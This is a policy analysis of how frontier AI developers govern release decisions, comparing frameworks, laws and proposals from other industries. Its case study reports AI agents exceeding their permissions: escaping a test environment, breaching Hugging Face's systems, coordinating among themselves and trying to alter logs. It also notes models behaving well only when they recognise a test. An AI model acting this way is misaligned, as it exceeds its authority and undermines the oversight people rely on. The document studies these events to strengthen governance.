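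Google DeepMind reveals much less about who decides. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a risky level of capability can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. High-risk uses inside the company need the same approval, but further development does not. The framework does not identify who holds this power over release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, calls the governance section thin. Google may well have a strong committee, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether its members are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

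| | Who recommends | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts and internal reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of decisions afterwards, but must approve those that rest largely on marginal risk |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A committee oversees decisions and can reverse them |
| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | An unnamed "governance function" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |

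### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, based on how fully the framework contained the commitment each criterion described. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

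The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Eight of the twelve frameworks mentioned no role like a bank's chief risk officer, and only Anthropic's described one in detail. Seven scored 0% for internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less for having a board committee that oversees risk.

| Criterion | Best of the twelve | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
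| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Risk governance as a whole | 49% (Anthropic) | 49% | 35% | 12% |

Most developers did better at explaining their procedures for approving or refusing development and deployment, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Scores were much lower on who may challenge these decisions, with seven of the twelve at 10% or less.

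A developer that copied the best commitment on each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. This was the widest such gap in the four areas that Stelling and colleagues examined. They tentatively explain it by noting that AI developers need only adopt risk officers, board committees and auditors from other industries, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This is plausible, but the research on bank risk officers found that it is easier to appoint someone to the role than to give them its authority.

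The scores measure written commitments, not practice. Amazon and Meta scored 0% for internal audit, although large listed companies normally have auditors. Their frameworks probably lack a commitment to have those auditors examine AI risks. A company with less capable models can also promise more, because it is less likely to have to delay a valuable product. Siméon Campos helped write both the evaluation and the proposal it is based on, so the benchmark is partly the evaluators' own work.

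Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the best score for a risk officer, but they could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still combines the two roles, because the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive.

### What has changed since

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the required board and trust approval in marginal-risk cases as an additional oversight commitment. The rewrite therefore gave Anthropic's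 directors a formal say over some decisions while removing a rule that could have determined the outcome.

In April the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive more than a month after the chief executive and the officer have decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish these reviews before the board considers the report.

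In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. It also began to prepare a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI can evidently halt training when its leaders want to, but a pause that follows a serious incident is weaker evidence that a safety official could have obtained one beforehand.

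According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained. If outsiders cannot easily tell whether a safety team still exists, they are even less likely to learn that its advice was rejected.

### What the EU Code and state laws require

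The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across society. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which contains more detailed commitments. Under Commitment 8, signatories agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four roles and to give each role the resources it needs.

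| Role | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks of particular models or activities | Heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | A chief auditor |

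This closely resembles the three lines model, with the board above the three lines. The Code does not require the person in the monitoring role to have a veto. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds that the Code lets companies decide how to structure assurance and whether to buy it from outside. A signatory could therefore fill all four roles and still let its chief executive release a model over everyone's objections, provided the company had judged the risk acceptable.

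California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the use of models inside the company and describe the internal governance practices that implement it. The law does not require a risk officer, a board committee or an audit team. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

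The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. If a framework requires a named officer to approve every release, a release without that approval is easy to prove, but a violation is much harder to identify if the framework refers only to an appropriate governance function.

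The law's protection for employees is more definite. It forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law does not, however, let these employees stop a model's release.

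### Three lines, auditors and a pause that anyone can start

In a 2023 article, Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt the three lines model, with research and product teams as the first line, risk and compliance specialists as the second, and internal auditors as the third. The first line would still decide whether to release a model, and the other two would only advise unless the company gave them more power.

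Schuett expected the model to help mainly by exposing gaps in coverage. For example, one team may test an AI model before its public release and another may protect it from theft, while nobody checks how the company's own researchers use it in the meantime. Assigning every risk to an owner, a monitor and an auditor would reveal the gap.

Gomez and colleagues worked out the third line in more detail. A chief auditor would propose an audit plan, the board would approve it, and the findings would go to the board. Auditors could examine three things:

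- the model itself, such as whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid
- the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring
- the company's governance, such as who can override an objection

Audits of the model provide the most direct evidence, but they need scarce experts, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so annual model audits could miss two or three releases. The rules on who approves a release might not change in that time.

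One proposal favours a chief auditor on the company's staff, with help from outside specialists. The company could then keep its most sensitive secrets among its own employees, while outsiders added expertise and credibility. Secure rooms and time-limited access could also protect secrets. The auditor would have no power to halt a release, and would have to persuade the board to act if they found that executives had ignored the release procedure.

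*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further and proposes giving junior staff the power to stop work. The proposal is for a hypothetical project in which the US government has taken control of developing AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. It draws on stop-work authority and on the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to halt a production line.

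Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this post and have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of a pause. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would reach the board and a senior government official a few hours later.

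The board would have the final say on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to include technical experts and to have legal authority from Congress. A supermajority of members would also have to approve the project's progress at several checkpoints, including the start of training, the first use inside the project and any grant of wider access to computer systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

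Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that somebody could use a pause to sabotage the project, which is partly why longer pauses need more senior approval. But the proposal is inconsistent about what happens by default. If a pause ends unless someone senior extends it, the worried engineer has only hours to persuade them, whereas if training cannot resume until the board accepts a safety case, the people who want to continue have to do the persuading. The second rule protects the engineer much better, but a company racing its competitors would find it harder to accept. A government project with no domestic rivals would feel less of that pressure, although it might still fear a foreign rival.

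The proposal also includes a slower process for disagreements that are not emergencies. A panel from outside the employee's chain of command would hear the objection, as happens at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could speak for the employee to keep her anonymous. The panel would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it, and the employee could appeal.

### Evaluators inside the company

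In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI developers accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees and be free to publish their findings. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

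The arrangement resembles the on-site supervision of the largest American banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar, replied that the two differ crucially because bank supervisors, unlike these evaluators, can give orders. An embedded evaluator who finds a dangerous model can tell the company and then the public, but the company may release the model anyway.

Hill is right about the powers, but orders are useful only if supervisors issue them in time. They did not do so at Silicon Valley Bank or Credit Suisse, where much of the criticism stayed private for years. An evaluator who can publish can make a problem known without an agency's permission, and customers, investors and legislators may react before a regulator would. They may also do nothing, particularly if the warning is technical or the evaluator has to leave out details that would help an attacker.

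Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a stronger version in October. An outside supervisor, neither paid by the developer nor answerable to it, would have a defined power to stop a system. The supervisor would also read a full record of each important decision, including who challenged it beforehand and what they argued. The public would see a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning. The supervisor would keep the names of those who objected confidential, so that a junior employee could object without being punished for it later.

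The proposal would introduce these powers in three steps. A developer would first publish who holds which power and how long it takes to build and to check a system. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop the system, and eventually a law would make the arrangement binding. The proposal cites banking supervision, which also began as an agreement among the banks. For now it calls only for the first step, which a developer can take alone without slowing down.

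Rosenbacke and colleagues want a developer to identify a person who owns each decision, and they do not accept a committee, a function or a job title instead. Current frameworks do not go that far. Google's refers to a function and OpenAI's to the company's leadership. Anthropic's comes closest, as it refers to two specific positions.

OpenAI began a pilot in November with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, meaning whether the models behave as intended. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings after a period of responsible disclosure. This delay is sensible when a finding describes a security flaw that the company still has to fix, but it would be harder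 to justify if the finding were that a model due for release the following week was unsafe.

### Amodei's plan for a law

Amodei moved closer to Hill's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where he outlined a law for the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators still could not give orders, but the government would have something close to release power over training.

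David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026). The objection is that established companies can use regulation to keep out competitors. If the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take up 0.25% of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion, but 10% of the budget of a newcomer that spends $500 million. The large company might welcome the rules because they would burden its challenger far more.

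A law can reduce this problem by covering only the largest developers, as California's does. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller companies unnecessary work. But a challenger would then face the full cost just as it became large enough to compete. The waiting period might have the opposite effect, since it would first delay the company with the strongest model, giving others time to catch up. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine where the thresholds fall and who would choose the evaluators, but it does not show that the government should lack the power to block a dangerous training run.

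## Which features carry over to an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework forbids releasing a model without extra safeguards if it gives beginners too much help with biological weapons. The company tests its finished model with a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of the real work. It has set the danger threshold at a 50% success rate among beginners who use the model, and 26 of 60 succeed, or 43%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from 31% to 56%, so the company can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on.

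A rival released a similar model on Monday, and the head of product wants to release this one on Thursday. The safety lead objects and wants to test another 180 people first, which would take three weeks and halve the uncertainty. If the success rate stayed at 43%, the top of the plausible range would then be just below 50%. Under current rules, the chief executive can hear them both and release the model anyway, without telling anyone outside the company that the safety lead objected.

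### A right for any employee to stop work

An AI developer could let any employee halt a training run, a test or a group of AI agents working inside the company. This would help with hazards that arise before release, but it would do little to stop a launch, because the chief executive could restart the launch an hour after an engineer halted it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a halt cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

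A company can give its employees the right to halt work on a suspicion without waiting for a law. It needs a switch that works, a promise not to punish false alarms, and a rule that someone other than the manager of the halted work decides when to restart it. A law could add a remedy for employees who are punished for using the right. California's protection covers employees who report to the authorities, but not those who halt a training run on a suspicion.

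The right to stop work is most likely to fail because nobody recognises the danger, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting a worrying capability well below the threshold for a pause, so that staff raise concerns before they are sure enough to stop work. The proposal also includes an emergency channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Both measures need few resources, and a developer that grants the right to stop work should adopt them too.

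### A review committee with outside members

A safety committee could review major releases, large training runs and unexplained incidents. If it advised the chief executive to wait, she could reject the advice. A British nuclear operator that did so would have to tell its regulator. An AI developer could choose to publish every override, but it could also stop once one became embarrassing. A lasting duty to report would require a law and a body to receive the reports, such as the EU's AI Office.

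Outside members of a safety committee would have careers that do not depend on the launch, unlike the members of an internal group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But they would rely on what staff sent them, as the committees at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) suggests a partial remedy from finance, where a different person tracks each type of risk, and they meet regularly as a committee. Someone who had to report on malware every week would find it harder to leave a strange test result off the agenda.

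### Waivers that the product team cannot grant

Somebody has to decide whether an inconclusive test counts as a pass. If the framework requires the whole plausible range to lie below 50%, the model has failed and Thursday's release needs a waiver. A waiver authority with no launch targets could refuse it, or grant it on condition that only vetted customers get the model until the larger test is finished. But if the framework requires only the measured figure of 43% to be below 50%, the model has passed and needs no waiver.

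The wording of the rule therefore determines whether a release goes ahead, which is why the product team should not control it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a practice from medical trials, where researchers write down what counts as a pass before they start. A company can adopt this practice on its own, and can give one person outside the product team the power to interpret the rule, grant exceptions and decide what counts as an anomaly.

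As in the shuttle programme, managers may find a way to avoid needing a waiver. Fines for breaking a framework would help if the rule were precise, although California's maximum fine may be less than a large developer earns from an extra day of sales. Even without a law, this feature is probably the most useful of the six for a company to adopt, because it can block a release without the safety lead having to win an argument that day.

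### A risk officer only the board can dismiss

If an AI developer gave its safety lead a risk officer's protection against dismissal, she could take her objection to the board without fearing that the chief executive would fire her. The board could then order a delay. The company can write the protection into its own rules, but those rules may be easy to change, so a law should require it to tell a regulator when the safety lead leaves and why.

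The protection does little if the directors want the release as much as the chief executive does. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, is one of the two who do not. A risk officer who appealed to the foundation's board would mostly be appealing to people who also oversee the business, although they have a duty to put the mission first in safety decisions.

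### A named accountable executive

Naming the chief executive as accountable would make her answerable for decisions she already controls, including whether to go ahead with the release and whether to pay for the larger test. It would not give anyone else the power to block the release. A company can publish her name and responsibilities now, but personal penalties need a law, such as the one that covers senior managers at British banks.

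Penalizing an executive for every bad outcome would encourage excessive caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to judging surgeons by their death rates, which encourages them to refuse the sickest patients. They would instead ask whether the executive disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the objection in writing. By that test, releasing the model on Thursday without answering the safety lead's objection would be a bad decision even if no harm followed.

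This feature could fail as it did at India's airlines, where subordinates took most of the blame. It is useful alongside the other five features but would be a weak substitute for any of them.

### A required release signature

A signatory who had to certify that the model was below the danger threshold could not honestly do so on Wednesday, so the release would have to wait. The company could require this signature on its own initiative, but the chief executive could also abolish the requirement or find a more agreeable signatory. Only a law can give the signature the force of a Qualified Person's certificate. The law would have to forbid release without the signature, say who is qualified to sign, and create a register that inspectors can read.

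The bigger difficulty is that a Qualified Person certifies a batch against limits that a regulator has approved, and no regulator has approved a limit on how much a model may help a beginner. A signatory who had to certify that a model was "safe" would therefore be giving an opinion, which managers could press her to change.

A developer could start with a narrower certificate, confirming that it had run every test in its framework, filed the results, and resolved each failed or inconclusive result under the written rules. A qualified engineer could check all of this now.

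The table shows how each feature would affect Thursday's release.

| Feature | Who could block the release if the company acted alone? | What would an outsider learn? | What would a law or outside body add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to stop work | Any employee, until the chief executive restarts the launch | Nothing | A remedy for reprisals |
| Review committee | Nobody, since it can only advise | Nothing, unless the company publishes overrides | A regulator that hears of an override in time to act |
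| Separate waiver authority | Its holder, if the rule covers inconclusive results | The rule, if the company publishes it | A penalty for proceeding without a waiver |
| Protected risk officer | The board, if she persuades it | Nothing, unless she leaves and the company discloses why | Notice to a regulator if she leaves |
| Accountable executive | The chief executive herself | Who made the decision | Personal penalties |
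| Release signature | The signatory, until the company changes its policy | Nothing | A ban on release without a certificate, and a public or official register |

### OpenAI's 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed them to. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates.

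| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders trace unusual activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that they do not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
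| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects it to the breach at Hugging Face |

A right to stop work would probably not have changed much in May or June. The team that saw the forbidden access did not grasp its significance, and the on-call staff considered a stop and advised against it. The right might have helped two other employees. According to a New York Times article also published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), they had warned top executives months before the breach. The executives told them that the tests had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release its models on time. With that right, the two employees could have halted the tests, but the executives would presumably have restarted them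 unless someone else controlled the restart.

People with authority over money and schedules had already received the warning, so making one of them accountable would have helped only if the threat of a penalty had changed their priorities. A protected risk officer could have taken the warning to the board if the employees had told her about it.

A review committee might have connected the events. When responders shut down the service on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know the significance of the messages between agents, which another team had noticed almost six weeks earlier. A committee that met monthly would have met at least once in between, but somebody would have had to put the messages on its agenda.

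An authority that controlled standards and anomalies would probably have acted soonest. If its rules had barred agents in a closed test from reaching the internet and required staff to report any exception, the team in May would have had to report the access as a breach, even without understanding what it meant. The authority could then have paused similar tests about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

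An independent safety authority would also have had a say in how OpenAI ran the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the evaluations lacked the safeguards and monitoring the company used elsewhere. OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. An authority with the power to grant waivers could have allowed this on condition that the monitoring stayed on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

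A release signature would not have applied, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A signature for restarting tests would have been more useful. On 7 July, four days before the break-in, OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but its incident leaders did not yet understand how the agents had been working together. An engineer who had to certify the restart could have refused until somebody explained this. This was the best opportunity to use release power, but the question looks obvious in hindsight, and an engineer who knew the release date might have accepted the repairs as enough.

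OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is an improvement because responders must now pause when they are uncertain. On 27 June the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if somebody had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, but it did not say in its August account whether those people will be independent of the research teams.

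Outsiders learned of OpenAI's role only on 21 July. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated the agents' behaviour, but only for 7–13 July, the period OpenAI set (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They therefore did not assess how staff and executives had handled the earlier warnings. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

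Disclosure helped even though it came late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A duty to report the first signs in May might have prompted that search two months earlier.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the incident was an ordinary failure of corporate oversight and that liability is a better response than technical fixes. They are right that people chose the tests, the safeguards and the schedule. But liability applies only after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident could cost $1 trillion and the company could pay at most $200 billion, it would face only a fifth of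 the potential loss. Liability and a safety authority also support each other, since the authority's written objection shows a court what managers knew.

### Differences that weaken the analogy

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said of methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity that "We are not starting from zero", but added that they may not be enough as AI agents become more capable (the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Several differences between AI and older industries support her caution, though none rules out all six features.

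A safety authority for AI would have no agreed standard to apply, but several industries created the authority first and wrote the standards later. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. Detailed banking law came afterwards. European Qualified Persons were certifying medicines for decades before regulators set limits for nitrosamines. The lack of a standard is a good reason not to rely on a release signature alone, but a company can still report overrides or give someone control over how anomalies are handled.

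**Rapid change.** Nuclear technology changes slowly, so its committees can meet just a few times a year. AI Frontiers replies that finance also changes fast, since a firm can lose millions on a trading floor in seconds. Stock exchanges cope partly by deciding in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops. The comparison addresses speed better than novelty, because an exchange knows to watch prices, while an AI developer may not know which new ability to test for.

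Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest tracking "review debt", the questions about one model that are still unresolved when work on the next begins. A developer could set a limit on these and refuse to start a larger training run until it had answered enough of them. Even a 30-minute rule may be too slow for agents that can do damage within minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically.

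**Risk before release.** Medicines mostly harm patients after they go on sale, but an AI model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could escape control during training. The law does not fully cover these risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model mainly responsible for the breach. A nuclear reactor is a better comparison than a medicine, because safety staff review its restart as well as its original design. A developer could require approval before training, internal use and any restart after an incident, though this would cause more delays.

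AI agents can interfere with safety checks in ways that a hazard like corroded steel cannot. In OpenAI's tests, for example, agents tried to alter logs. Banks face a similar problem because traders can hide losses, so they have other people settle the trades and keep the records. An AI developer can likewise keep its logs on systems that the agents cannot reach. This helps less if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, so a signatory should treat a clean test result as weaker evidence than a pharmacist would.

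**Few experts are independent.** Many of the people who can judge an advanced model work for an AI developer, used to, or hope to. Aviation has a similar shortage, which is why the FAA relies on Boeing's engineers. This is a precedent for AI, but also a warning about relying on a company's own staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the experts. They also propose fixed terms and a waiting period before an expert can take a job at a company she has supervised. Sharing a small team among several developers would use scarce expertise better than a separate outside committee at each one, though it would need strict rules on trade secrets.

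Most places have no regulator that licenses AI developers, so nobody can withdraw a developer's licence for ignoring its signatory. Insurers, cloud providers or large customers could insist on a contract that lets an outside body stop a release. But Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing a very expensive stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. Contracts are a reasonable way to test the arrangement while legislators write a law, but they will not stop a determined company from leaving.

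**Pressure from rivals.** NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman both urged caution in September amid fears that the industry was moving too fast. A company that waits three weeks may lose customers to a rival whose model is no safer. Drug companies compete too, but every manufacturer in the EU needs a Qualified Person, so none can gain an advantage there by doing without one. Until a law does the same for AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only when enough developers have signed up, as many treaties do. These stops would still not bind any developer that refused to sign.

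Rivalry is a weaker excuse for leaving out the features that take little time. In the invented case, the company could have written its rule for inconclusive results months earlier and recruited 240 people for the first test instead of 60. It would have had a clearer answer before its rival released anything.
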